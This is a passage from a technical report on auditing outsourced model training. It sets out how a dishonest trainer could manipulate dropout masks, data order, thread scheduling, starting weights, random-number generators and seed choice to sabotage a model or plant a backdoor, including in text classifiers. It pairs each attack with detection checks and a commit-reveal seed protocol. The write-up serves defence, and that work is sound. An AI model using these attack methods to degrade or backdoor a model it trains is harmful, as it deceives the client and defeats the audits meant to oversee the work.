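This calculation holds only if the group of units is chosen independently of the mask being tested. Honest dropout switches off about 256 of the 512 units for every image, so anyone who looks at a mask can find 51 that were all off. An auditor can instead find suspicious units in one batch and test them on another, or count how often each unit is off. With honest dropout, the probability that a given unit is off for every image in a batch of 128 is $2^{-128}$, and the probability that this happens to any of the 512 units is below $2^{-119}$. The neuron separation attack has to keep its reserved units off almost all the time, so one recorded batch would normally expose it.

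Counting the units dropped for each image reveals sample dropping. In the company's layer of 4,096 units, honest dropout switches off an average of 2,048 units per photograph, with a standard deviation of 32. The attack switches off all 4,096 for a violent photograph and about 1,820 for each of the others, which is seven standard deviations below the mean. If a weaker version dropped 70% of the units for each target image, every target's count would still be more than 25 standard deviations above the mean, so weakening the attack removes much of the damage and hardly helps to hide it.

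To catch min activation reliably, the auditor needs the layer's inputs as well as the masks. With the inputs, the auditor can identify the 51 largest values for an image, and honest dropout would drop all of them with probability $2^{-51}$. The published version is also detectable because it drops exactly the declared share every time, whereas PyTorch randomly drops or keeps each unit separately, so the total varies. In the company's layer, an honest run would drop exactly 204,800 units in about one batch in 800. An attacker could easily vary the number, but could not remove the link between large values and dropped units, because the attack depends on it.

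Yuan and colleagues also say that recording every mask would take too many resources. This is hard to accept for the photo company, because a log needs one bit per draw and the layer's 20 billion draws would fill about 2.6 gigabytes. The client in the paper's example had already recorded most of the evidence. If a unit's logged input is nonzero and its output is zero, the layer dropped that unit. Only units whose input was already zero are ambiguous, and the rest would be more than enough for these tests. The client checked that each value was allowed but never checked the pattern of dropped units.

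Storing dropout masks becomes a problem for larger runs. The masks for a single layer of 768 units would take up almost a terabyte over 10 billion tokens of text. But nobody has to store masks that the auditor can regenerate from the declared seed and device.

A log is useful only if it describes the masks that the layer applied. A dishonest provider could log honestly drawn masks but train with others. The auditor therefore has to recompute some steps and check whether the logged masks produce the recorded weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest another way to detect manipulated masks, which is to draw them from random numbers that others can verify cryptographically. However, the tests above cannot catch a trainer who tries many seeds and keeps a favourable one, because that trainer draws every mask honestly.

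The provider can therefore attribute the manipulated masks to chance only when nobody can record or recompute them. With a reliable record, it can still blame a software bug. A proof that the program chooses masks without reading the data would rule out all four attacks in advance, since each depends on the values or the labels.

### Signs in the finished model

None of the four attacks plants a trigger, so the damage affects ordinary images, and a client without the masks can still see it in the results on an ordinary test set. An earlier attack that manipulates masks is harder to test for. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) trains a network to misbehave when certain units are off. The backdoor activates only when dropout happens to switch off those units during prediction, so it has no effect in a model that turns dropout off after training,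 as most do.

The company should check the training loss, the precision and recall for each category, and how often the model predicts each one. A loss that never improves fits min activation, and a category the model never predicts fits sample dropping. Predicting one category far too often, with higher recall and lower precision, fits neuron separation. The version that attacks recall has the opposite effect. Honest training can also produce most of these signs.

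In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of several networks 16 times with identical settings and found that untampered runs can fail in ways that look much like attacks. On MNIST, four of the 16 runs of LeNet5, a small, old network, ended below 20% accuracy, which is what the min activation attack would produce. Networks of this family also failed on single classes. The worst run of LeNet1, which is even smaller, reached 87.8% accuracy overall against 98.6% for the best, and the accuracy on one digit differed by 99.6 points between runs. The sample dropping attack on MNIST gave very similar results, with 88.0% accuracy overall and one digit almost never recognised.

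Larger networks fail less dramatically, but their accuracy on a single class still varies a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, Pham and colleagues saw accuracy on bees range from 22.7% to 72.7% between honest runs, while overall accuracy varied by 2.8 points. With all seeds fixed, leaving only numerical variation, accuracy on camels still ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 22 bees and 21 camels, so a single bee image changes accuracy on bees by 4.5 points. If the true accuracy on a class is 80%, the standard error is about 8.5 points with 22 test images and 2 points with 400. The company should therefore set aside a few hundred test images of each category it cares about. More images reduce measurement error but not the real differences between runs. For example, LeNet5 missed all 261 test images of the digit 0 in its worst run.

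Zhuang and colleagues found that, across honest runs of ResNet18, the standard deviation of accuracy on the least stable class was four times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.17 and 0.25 points, so the least stable class had one of roughly 0.7 and 6 points. The 17.8-point rise in recall for apples would then be about three standard deviations for the least stable class, which is suspicious but not conclusive with 100 classes to look through. The fall in precision is much larger, but the study doesn't report how much precision varies between honest runs. If the company checks precision and recall for all 100 classes against a threshold that honest results cross 5% of the time, it should also expect about ten false alarms.

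Some causes are built into the data or settings, so they will appear in every honest run. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues, 2023) traces large swings in accuracy between groups to unstable learning on groups with few examples. Data augmentation can also lower accuracy on particular classes while raising the average. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) examines earlier findings that strong random cropping lowers accuracy on some ImageNet classes by up to 20%. A close crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, so the model learns to label wheels as cars. This raises false positives for cars, much as neuron separation would.

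Part of that loss was an artefact of the test labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every reasonable label for an image, no class lost more than 11 points. Before suspecting the trainer, the company should look at the photographs counted as errors and compare the model with an honest one trained with the same augmentation. If an unexplained drop remains, the company can use the masks to check whether dropout caused it.

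### Language models

This attack can't work on many language models during pretraining, because they don't use dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) says that typical rates fell from 0.5 in the original method to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and that the developers of the later LLaMA models report no dropout. Large models have less need for it because they usually train on their text only once, so they have little chance to memorise it.

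Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two Pythia models of different sizes, with and without dropout. The versions without dropout did better on language modelling, grammar and question answering, and slightly better on logical inference. A client who orders this kind of pretraining can therefore declare a dropout rate of zero without hurting performance, and any dropped unit then violates the specification. The photo company may need dropout, because its network sees the same 50,000 photographs a hundred times and could overfit without it.

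Developers often use dropout again in fine-tuning, where a model sees a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues used it in both of their fine-tuning tasks, at a rate of 0.15 in one. A company that fine-tunes a language model to classify posts is in much the same position as the photo company.

Nobody seems to have tested the attacks in this setting, but the low rates should make them harder. Min activation was already much weaker at a rate of 0.1 in the image experiments, and sample dropping could remove a class only if it made up less than a tenth of the batch. Neuron separation with a tenth of the units reserved would use up all the drops expected at a rate of 0.1, so the other units would almost never be dropped. The pattern would also be even less likely to arise by chance, because the probability that 51 given units are all off for one example falls from $2^{-51}$ at a rate of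 0.5 to $10^{-51}$ at 0.1.

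## Detecting manipulated data order, scheduling and starting weights

Even without dropout, training uses randomness to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. An attacker who controls either can harm the model even if the photographs, labels and loss computation match the specification. If several threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) train the model, an attacker can also harm it by controlling when each one runs.

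### Why order matters

Each batch moves the weights, so the next batch's gradient depends on what came before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, wrote out this dependence for one pass of $N$ batches. With weights $\theta_1$ at the start, learning rate $\eta$ and a loss $L_j$ for each batch, plain gradient descent ends at

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

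The single sum is the same for every batch order. The double sum has one term for each pair of batches. Each term multiplies the gradient of the earlier batch, $k$, by the second derivatives of the later batch, $j$, which describe how that batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the two batches changes the term.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and batch B has the loss $2(\theta-1)^2$. Training on A and then B takes the weight from 2 to 1.8 to 1.48. Training on B first takes it to 1.6 and then 1.44. The two final weights differ by 0.04, which equals the double sum, $0.1^2 \times (4 \times 2 - 1 \times 4)$.

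One pass through the photo company's data has 500 batches, which form 124,750 pairs, so small differences can add up. The formula explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect, because the terms it leaves out are large in a long pass with a high learning rate. The effect doesn't require a large network. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to data sorted by error, one point at a time, the line's two parameters kept oscillating around the best values. Using batches of four points damped the oscillation.

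### Reordering and reshuffling

The attack code can sit in the part of the program that picks the examples, or in the operating system, the disk or the storage system. Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches but still uses each one once per pass through the data. Replacement also lets examples repeat or drop out.

Searching for the order that makes the double sum as harmful as possible would take a lot of computation, so the attacker sorts by loss, because badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients. An attacker who cannot see the model trains a surrogate, a separate and usually smaller network, on the same batches and uses its losses instead. This attacker records the data during the first pass. In later passes, the attacker supplies the data from low loss to high, from high to low, or in one of two orders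 that alternate between the low and high ends.

The table shows the range of test accuracy across these four orders, with batches of 32. AG News is a set of news articles labeled by topic.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, same batches in every pass | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, new batches in every pass | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
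| Reshuffling, data recorded once | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, data loaded again in every pass | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

Reordering the training batches cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, but the drop almost vanished when the program drew new batches for every pass, so the order by itself seems to do little harm. In the damaging version, the attacker replays recorded batches with the same random crops and rotations each time, which removes the variety that augmentation normally provides. Training accuracy rose above 99%, which suggests that the network memorised the repeated images.

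Reshuffling is far more destructive, because individual examples differ from one another much more than batch averages do. The CIFAR-10 figures for reshuffling understate the damage because they are the best results from each run and come from the first pass, while the attacker was still recording. After that, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

No client would accept such a model, so a saboteur might attack only one pass through the data. In one test, reordering during the tenth pass left accuracy about 3 points lower at the hundredth. That loss could be partly chance, because the figures in the table come from single runs, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of test accuracy at 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text.

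### Backdoors from clean photographs

A weight update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and quite different sets of photographs can have similar averages. To plant a backdoor in the company's model, the attacker would privately build a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ of photographs with the coloured square, all labelled harmless, and calculate its gradient. The attacker then searches the company's data $X$ for a clean batch $X_i$ with nearly the same gradient:

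$$\min_{X_i \subset X} \left\| \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla_\theta L(X_i, \theta_k) \right\|^2$$

The program trains only on the clean batch, with its correct labels, but this changes the weights roughly as training on the poisoned batch would have.

Finding the best match is intractable, so Shumailov and colleagues tried 300 random batches each time and kept the closest. They also used ordinary examples for up to 30% of each batch, so that the model kept learning its main task. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five manipulated batches. The next table shows how often an input with the trigger received the attacker's label. The image model is a standard network, VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10.

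| Trigger | Batch size | No attack | With access to the model | With a surrogate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | 32 | 10.9% | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 56.3% ± 19.6 |
| | 128 | 10.0% | 69.5% ± 20.7 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| Nine white lines | 32 | 10.9% | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 17.6% ± 3.7 |
| | 128 | 10.0% | 21.8% ± 4.5 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |
| 50 commas in a text | 32 | 16.3% | 68.8% ± 23.5 | 58.0% ± 19.9 |
| | 128 | 0.2% | 5.1% ± 1.5 | 3.2% ± 2.3 |

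The paper's main results, 91% when the attacker has access to the model and 68% without it, come from different batch sizes. Ordinary poisoning with altered images reached over 99%. The margins are standard deviations across target classes, so the attack works much better for some classes than for others. The flag-like pattern affects 30% of the image, and the white lines did little better than no attack when the attacker had only a surrogate. A trigger as small as the company's coloured square might not work at all. Still, the successful attack with batches of 32 lowered accuracy on clean images only from 79.6% to 78.5%, so an ordinary test would not reveal it.

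Shumailov and colleagues argue that clean data can imitate any poisoned gradient if the gradients vary in every direction, and that more data makes this easier. But the gradients of 50,000 examples span at most 50,000 directions, and networks like these have millions of weights, so the gradients can't vary in every direction. The only evidence that the attack works is therefore experimental, and the experiments used small images and, for text, a very simple classifier.

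The search is practical at this scale. Matching ten batches takes 3,000 trial gradients, which in the company's run would need about as much computing as six passes on top of the hundred it ordered. Each trial takes more computing for a larger model, and nobody seems to have shown that 300 trials per batch would still be enough.

### Checking the order

The company's program should use each photograph exactly once per pass, so the auditor can start by counting how often each one appears. Replacement normally fails this check because some photographs appear twice or not at all, but reordering and reshuffling pass it. An attacker could probably hide matched batches from it too, by leaving the chosen photographs out of the rest of the pass. Counting also helps little if the specification lets the program draw each photograph independently, since an honest pass would then miss about 37% of them.

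An auditor can catch all three manipulations by comparing the order used in training with the order the seed produces. The auditor regenerates the shuffle for each pass and checks that every photograph is in the expected position. A log of all 5 million positions over a hundred passes takes only about 10 megabytes. The auditor should also regenerate the augmentation draws, which would expose an attacker who keeps reusing the same crops. This comparison, too, misses a trainer who picks a favourable seed.

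An attacker who controls the storage can return photograph 4,032 when the program requests photograph 17, and a log of positions will still show the correct order. The program should therefore record a hash of each photograph as it arrives, before augmentation. The hashes take about 160 megabytes for the whole run. As with dropout masks, the auditor still has to check the log by recomputing some steps.

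Without a seed, the auditor can still check whether the photographs were sorted by loss. Using the checkpoint from the start of a pass, the auditor calculates each photograph's loss and correlates it with the photograph's position in that pass. For 50,000 photographs in honest random order, the correlation should be within about 0.01 of zero. Sorting by loss would produce a strong correlation, and comparing neighbouring batches would reveal an alternating order. A few matched batches would hardly affect either measure.

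### Order in language-model training

Most evidence on how data order affects language models comes from attempts to improve training. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict how a model would turn out under a different order without retraining it. They train the model once, save its checkpoints, and use an expansion much like the one above to estimate how each update would have changed.

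The test used a model with 636 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles in 256 batches. The best order found gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The improvement is under 4%, and the method's prediction for that order was off by more than half of the improvement.

An attacker could use the same search to find harmful data orders. However, the method needs gradient terms for every combination of checkpoint and batch, which means 65,536 combinations for 256 batches but 10 billion for 100,000 batches. A short fine-tuning run is therefore a more realistic target than pretraining.

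In a smaller test with eight batches, Yang and colleagues found that the model retained the last batches best. Someone who controls only the order could therefore give certain documents more influence by placing them at the end. Honest trainers also arrange data deliberately, for example from easy to hard. The specification should state any ordering rule, so that the auditor can compare the order with that rule instead of with a random shuffle.

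Backdoors from clean data probably don't carry over to pretraining. The comma trigger became much weaker as the batch grew from 32 to 128 texts, and pretraining batches are usually far larger. The surrogate attack also uses its first pass to record data, and pretraining usually has no second pass, though this would not stop a provider that already has the text.

### Manipulated thread scheduling

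In asynchronous training, several threads calculate gradients on their own batches and update one shared set of weights without waiting for each other. By the time a thread applies its gradient, other threads may have changed the weights. This normally does little harm, because the threads run at similar speeds.

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker who controls the operating system could exploit these delays by pausing threads. Because the attacker doesn't need to change the code, data or weights, the attack works even inside a secure enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system cannot read or alter.

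In the simplest version, the attacker pauses a thread while the learning rate is 0.1 and releases it near the end of training, when the other threads have moved on to 0.001. The thread still uses the old rate, so its update is a hundred times too large. Several such updates can reduce a fully trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from over 90% to the level of random guessing.

A more selective attacker waits until the thread has drawn a batch with unusually many images of one class. The operating system can count these images by watching which parts of memory the thread reads. With batches of 64, one class makes up 30% of a batch only once or twice in 200 passes through the training data. Two updates from such batches raised the share of test images that the model assigned to the target class from about 10% to between 26% and 37%, depending on the class.

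Another version of the attack does not need an outdated learning rate. The attacker makes many threads calculate gradients from the same old weights, using batches that favour the same class, and then releases the threads together. Each update is small, so this version needs many more threads. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested up to 1,000.

All three versions of the attack must happen just before training ends, or later updates will undo the damage. Nobody demonstrated the whole attack in one system. The accuracy figures come from PyTorch code modified to make the harmful updates directly. A separate prototype showed that the operating system could count images and pause threads in an enclave, but it did not train a working model.

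Because an auditor cannot regenerate the schedule from a seed, the training program (inside the enclave, if there is one) should log each update's thread, batch and learning rate, and how many other updates occurred between reading the weights and changing them. The first two versions can be detected by an outdated learning rate. The third produces a cluster of long delays, all on batches that favour the same class. A provider could blame a busy machine for one long delay, but hardly for a series of delays that all favour one class.

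Even with this log, an auditor might not be able to repeat the run, because threads that write without locks can overlap partway through an update. Making the threads wait for each other after every pass blocks the attacks that use an old learning rate, but not the one that uses old weights. The company can avoid all three attacks by declaring synchronous training, in which the threads combine their gradients before each update, though this may be slower.

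### Rearranged starting weights

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, no gradient passes through it and it stops learning. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* describes an attack that creates such units by rearranging the starting weights.

The attacker collects a layer's smallest weights, most of them negative, and assigns them to the same units, which then output zero. In the next layer, the attacker puts negative weights on the connections from the units that are still active, so the next layer's units output zero as well. Splitting both layers in half this way blocks nearly all the data. A milder version leaves a few units active so that the network still learns something.

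Because the attack only rearranges weights, their average, spread and histogram stay the same. The attack held accuracy on MNIST to 50% or less, compared with over 98% normally. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, fell from over 90% to slightly above 50%, and a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% to about 50%. The attacker has to leave very few units active, because 10 to 12 were enough for the fully connected networks to learn MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as well as usual.

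A client with a new dataset may not know what accuracy to expect, and the training loss doesn't look obviously wrong. The paper also reviewed 115 programming-forum questions about failing networks, and the advice could have exposed the attack in only four of them. The attack works only if the affected layers block the flow of data. Many newer networks have connections that bypass layers, so their data flow would probably be harder to block.

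Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to switch off ReLU units through data order alone. Their attacker repeatedly picks the example whose update most reduces the sum of the weights in one layer. Placing 100 chosen examples at the start lowered MNIST accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04% after five passes through the data. They ran each setting only once, and 50 chosen examples did less harm than 20, so chance could explain much of the difference. The attacker needs at least half a million trial updates to choose the 100 examples, while the five passes process only 300,000 examples in total.

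Li and colleagues did much more damage with 200 artificial images designed using a network already weakened by data ordering or rearranged weights. Most of the resulting models reached only 86% to 88% accuracy, even though the victim used its own starting weights and shuffled its data. An audit of the data order would miss this attack, but a hash of the dataset would reveal the added images.

To detect rearranged weights, the auditor regenerates the starting weights from the declared seed, rule and device and compares them with the trainer's before the first step. If the company is fine-tuning an existing model, the auditor compares file hashes instead. Chance can't credibly explain such a rearrangement, because even in a layer with only 100 weights, the probability that the 50 smallest all land in the top half is about one in $10^{29}$.

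If the seed is missing, the auditor can average the weights that feed each unit. In a layer with 512 inputs and a weight standard deviation of 0.0625, the averages should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Splitting the layer in half moves the averages of the blocked units to about −0.05, which is 18 standard deviations below zero. A histogram of the whole layer misses this because it doesn't show where each weight is.

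## Generating random numbers that the trainer cannot choose

Checking that a run's random draws match its declared seed proves little if the generator is corrupt on both the trainer's and the verifier's machines, or if the trainer tried many seeds and kept a favourable one.

### Default generators and seeds

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the PRNGs in popular machine-learning software and found no common practice for choosing a seed when the user sets none.

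| Software | Default generator | Seed if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on CPUs, Philox on GPUs | Operating system's random source (system time on 32-bit Windows) |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system's random source |
| JAX | ThreeFry | No default, the user must supply one |
| Keras | Generator of the framework underneath | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| Keras inside TensorFlow | TensorFlow's generator | A random whole number from 1 to a billion |
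| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system's random source |

A fixed seed makes a run easy to replay, but it also lets an attacker predict the random numbers. A fresh seed from the operating system is hard to predict, but an auditor can't regenerate the numbers unless the program records the seed. Seeds based on the time are a poor compromise because an attacker can guess them. TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, adds noise to protect the participants' data and seeds that noise from the server's clock. A participant who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only 10 million seeds to try at microsecond precision.

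As far as Prabhu and colleagues could tell, none of these projects runs its generator through a standard set of statistical tests. Most check only that the same seed gives the same output and that the output matches the algorithm. PyTorch has one test of a distribution's shape, but it covers a module that none of PyTorch's machine-learning functions use.

Their own tool, RNGGuard, first analyses a framework's source code to find every function that depends on its basic random functions. When the user then imports RNGGuard at the top of the training script, it replaces those basic functions in memory. In static mode, it supplies a safely seeded generator wherever the program hasn't specified one, and a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also tests samples of 100 numbers against the distribution they should follow, and warns the user if the match is so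 poor that properly generated numbers would do worse only 1% of the time.

One pass through CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For training with privacy noise, static mode added 16.5% to the time. Dynamic testing raised the time from 55 seconds to 571 when training had to wait for each test, and to 108 when the tests ran in parallel on every tenth sequence. RNGGuard detected a test attack that replaced normally distributed starting weights with uniform ones.

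At the 1% threshold, testing all 20 billion dropout draws in the photo company's run would produce about two million false warnings. RNGGuard also runs on the trainer's machine, so a dishonest provider can leave it out. It is more useful to an honest trainer who doesn't trust the libraries. That trainer should record the seeds RNGGuard supplies, or nobody will be able to replay the run.

### A generator with one altered bit

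A small change inside a generator can be enough to mislead a client. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method that measures how robust a model's prediction is. It adds normally distributed noise to an input thousands of times and counts how often the model gives each answer. From the counts it calculates a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input should alter the answer:

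$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. If biased noise raises the first probability to 0.99 and lowers the second to 0.01, the radius becomes 0.58, although the model is no more robust.

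Dahiya and colleagues altered the function in NumPy that produces random 64-bit integers. When NumPy turns the integer into a normally distributed number, one of the 64 bits determines its sign. The strongest version of the attack always sets that bit to zero, so all the noise is positive. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 28% of those whose predicted class stayed the same received a radius more than one and a half times too large, and the worst was 81 times too large. A milder version that changed only some of the signs did this to 9% of the images.

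Dahiya and colleagues report that the altered generator passed the 15 statistical tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, with default settings. That result probably depends on the strength of the attack and the amount of output tested. If one bit in 64 is always zero, a million bits should contain about 7,800 fewer ones than expected. That is more than 15 standard deviations below the mean, so counting the ones would reveal the alteration. The strongest attack is also visible in the results. When Dahiya and colleagues produced the same all-positive noise directly, the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500.

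A simpler check is to run the installed generator with a known seed and compare the output with published values, which reveals even a single wrong bit. Framework developers already do this in their tests, but the client needs the check run on the copy installed on the training machine. The auditor should also regenerate draws with a separate implementation, because a second copy of the corrupted NumPy would reproduce the corrupted draws.

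### Random-looking masks that follow the labels

Even a perfect test of the numbers would miss some manipulation, because honest dropout has to satisfy a condition that involves the data as well. The mask $m$ for a photograph must not depend on its content $x$ or label $y$:

$$P(m \mid x, y) = P(m)$$

A test of the masks alone can only examine $P(m)$. Suppose an attacker honestly draws 100 masks for a batch of 100 photographs, then gives the violent images the masks that switch off the most units. If the photographs are in random order, the sequence of masks has exactly the same distribution as in honest training, so no statistical test of the masks alone can detect this. The attack would do much less harm than the published dropout attacks because none of the masks switches off close to the whole layer, though nobody seems to have measured how much harm it would do.

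An auditor with the labels could find the link by counting dropped units for each category. But the attacker could link the masks to something else, such as brightness or the coloured square, and the auditor would then have to guess what to look for. The auditor can expose any such link by comparing each photograph's mask with the one the seed assigns to it.

### What the trainer gains by choosing the seed

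A trainer who controls every draw can produce any mask. A trainer who controls only the seed has to accept everything that follows from it, and a short derivation shows how much this restricts an attacker. Suppose some outcome has probability $p$ in honest training, and the trainer tries $K$ seeds that behave like independent honest runs. The probability of getting the outcome at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^K \le Kp$$

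A trainer who tries $K = 1/p$ seeds has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that produces an event of probability $p$. A thousand seeds are therefore usually enough to find a one-in-a-thousand event, but the chance of finding a one-in-a-billion event is at most one in a million.

If a result such as a model's accuracy is normally distributed, the same reasoning gives the distance from the mean that the trainer can expect to reach.

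| Seeds tried | Expected highest result, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The best run reached 90.83%, 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst reached 89.01%, 4.4 below it. In fine-tuning on ImageNet with 50 seeds, the best and worst accuracies differed by only about half a point.

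A trainer therefore can't reproduce the dropout attack by choosing a seed. Finding a seed that keeps even one unit off for a whole batch of 128 images would mean trying more than $10^{35}$ seeds, and the attack needs dozens of units off for nearly the entire run.

The derivation limits how improbable the outcome can be, but not how harmful it can be. A quarter of the honest LeNet5 runs of Pham and colleagues failed almost completely, so a trainer who wanted such a failure would need to try only about four seeds. Choosing among seeds can also lower accuracy on a single class more than overall accuracy. If accuracy on the least stable of 100 classes has a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the ResNet18 runs of Zhuang and colleagues, the worst of 1,000 seeds would be about 19 points below average on that class, assuming a normal distribution. However, the attacker might care about a different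 class, and would have to pay for 1,000 training runs.

An attacker can sometimes search for a useful seed without training any models. Suppose the attacker wants three particular photographs in the last batch of the final pass. This happens by chance about once in 130 million shuffles, and the attacker can test each seed just by generating its shuffle. Getting five particular photographs there would take tens of trillions of seeds.

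Also, a lucky or unlucky seed may not have the same effect on new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes seeds with over 95% accuracy in a setup that averages 94.42%, and warns that picking them could merely fit the seed to the test set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), picking the seed with the lowest validation loss reduced the loss on separate test data by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, but the median reduction was only 0.003. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports significant differences between the best and worst seeds on four language tasks. Its significance levels are probably too optimistic, because it picked out the best and worst seeds before testing the difference between them. An attacker can expect to keep some of the effect on new photographs, but perhaps not all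 of it.

Honest trainers also try several seeds, which *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats as a safe and normal way to select a model. The client has to say in advance how many runs the trainer may make, because otherwise a search for a bad seed would look like ordinary tuning.

### Agreeing on a seed

The client can prevent the search by making sure that the trainer learns the seed only after everything else is fixed. One way to do this is as follows:

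1. The client and trainer agree on the whole specification except the seed, including the PRNG algorithm and the order of the photographs in the file. Both sign its hash, $h$.
2. The client picks 256 random bits, $r_C$, and sends the trainer only their hash.
3. The trainer picks 256 random bits, $r_T$, and sends them to the client.
4. The client reveals $r_C$. The trainer checks it against the hash from step 2, and both compute the seed $s = \text{Hash}(h, r_C, r_T)$.
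5. The training program calculates every draw from the seed and the draw's place in the run: $u = F_s(\text{purpose}, \text{layer}, \text{step}, \text{position})$.
6. The trainer records a hash of the draws at each step, and the auditor regenerates the draws and compares.

The hash in step 2 is a commitment, which binds the client to $r_C$ and hides the value as long as nobody can guess it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a commitment that failed to hide its contents. The cryptographer Charles Hoskinson had posted the hash of an unpublished paper's title to prove later that he knew it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. Nobody can guess 256 random bits, but a 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all quickly. Anyone who commits to a short or predictable value should therefore add a long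 random string to it before hashing.

The order of the steps matters because a trainer that saw $r_C$ before picking $r_T$ could try many values and keep the one that gave the best seed. Because the client reveals its number last, the trainer also can't back out after seeing an unfavourable result. It could still claim a crash and ask for a new seed, which would give it another try each time the client agreed. After a crash, the run should therefore continue from its last checkpoint with the same seed. If the client has allowed ten runs, both sides can add the run number to the hash and keep the records of all ten.

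The client could also supply the seed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists this as one of three ways to secure the randomness. In the other two, either the trainer proves that it sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together. Letting the trainer contribute to the seed protects the trainer if the client, or one of the client's employees, picks a bad seed and then disputes the result.

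Step 5 gives each draw an address, so an auditor checking the company's dropout layer at training step 31,207 can calculate that step's 409,600 draws without first generating the nearly 13 billion before them. Philox and ThreeFry already work this way because they scramble a counter. Addresses also leave only one valid mask for each training step. With a generator that produces its numbers in sequence, such as the Mersenne Twister, malicious code could discard draws until a convenient mask came up, and every mask would still come from the declared seed's sequence.

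Dahiya and colleagues note that the designers of Philox deliberately weakened its cipher for speed. A sensible design uses a cryptographic function to derive a key for each layer and step, then uses Philox to expand that key into the many draws. The parties should compare the raw integers, because rounding can vary between machines when the integers are converted to normally distributed numbers. For 50,000 training steps, the hashes in step 6 total only 1.6 megabytes, so the auditor can check the draws for every training step and replay only a sample to confirm that the program applied them.

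### Why the data must come first

If the seed is public before the data is frozen, an attacker who can edit the dataset knows how the program will shuffle it and can rearrange the file so that the declared shuffle produces any order they like for one pass. For example, they could place the matched batches of Shumailov and colleagues where they want them. Three to five of these batches were usually enough to plant a backdoor. The photographs, labels and seed would pass inspection, and the order would match the declared shuffle.

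Someone who contributes only part of the data could also use the seed. They would know which crop and dropout mask will be used with each of their photographs, and could design the photographs accordingly. Knowing the seed removes uncertainty that a poisoner normally has to work around, though there seems to be no experiment on this kind of attack.

A programmer who knows the seed can also write many equivalent versions of the script, for instance by changing the order in which it creates two layers, and keep the version that gives the most useful draws. Including $h$ in the seed stops this, because any change to the code or data produces a completely different seed. The parties still have to fix $h$ before they exchange their random numbers, or the attacker could try small changes until one gave a seed that helped the attack.

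### Checking draws while the seed stays secret

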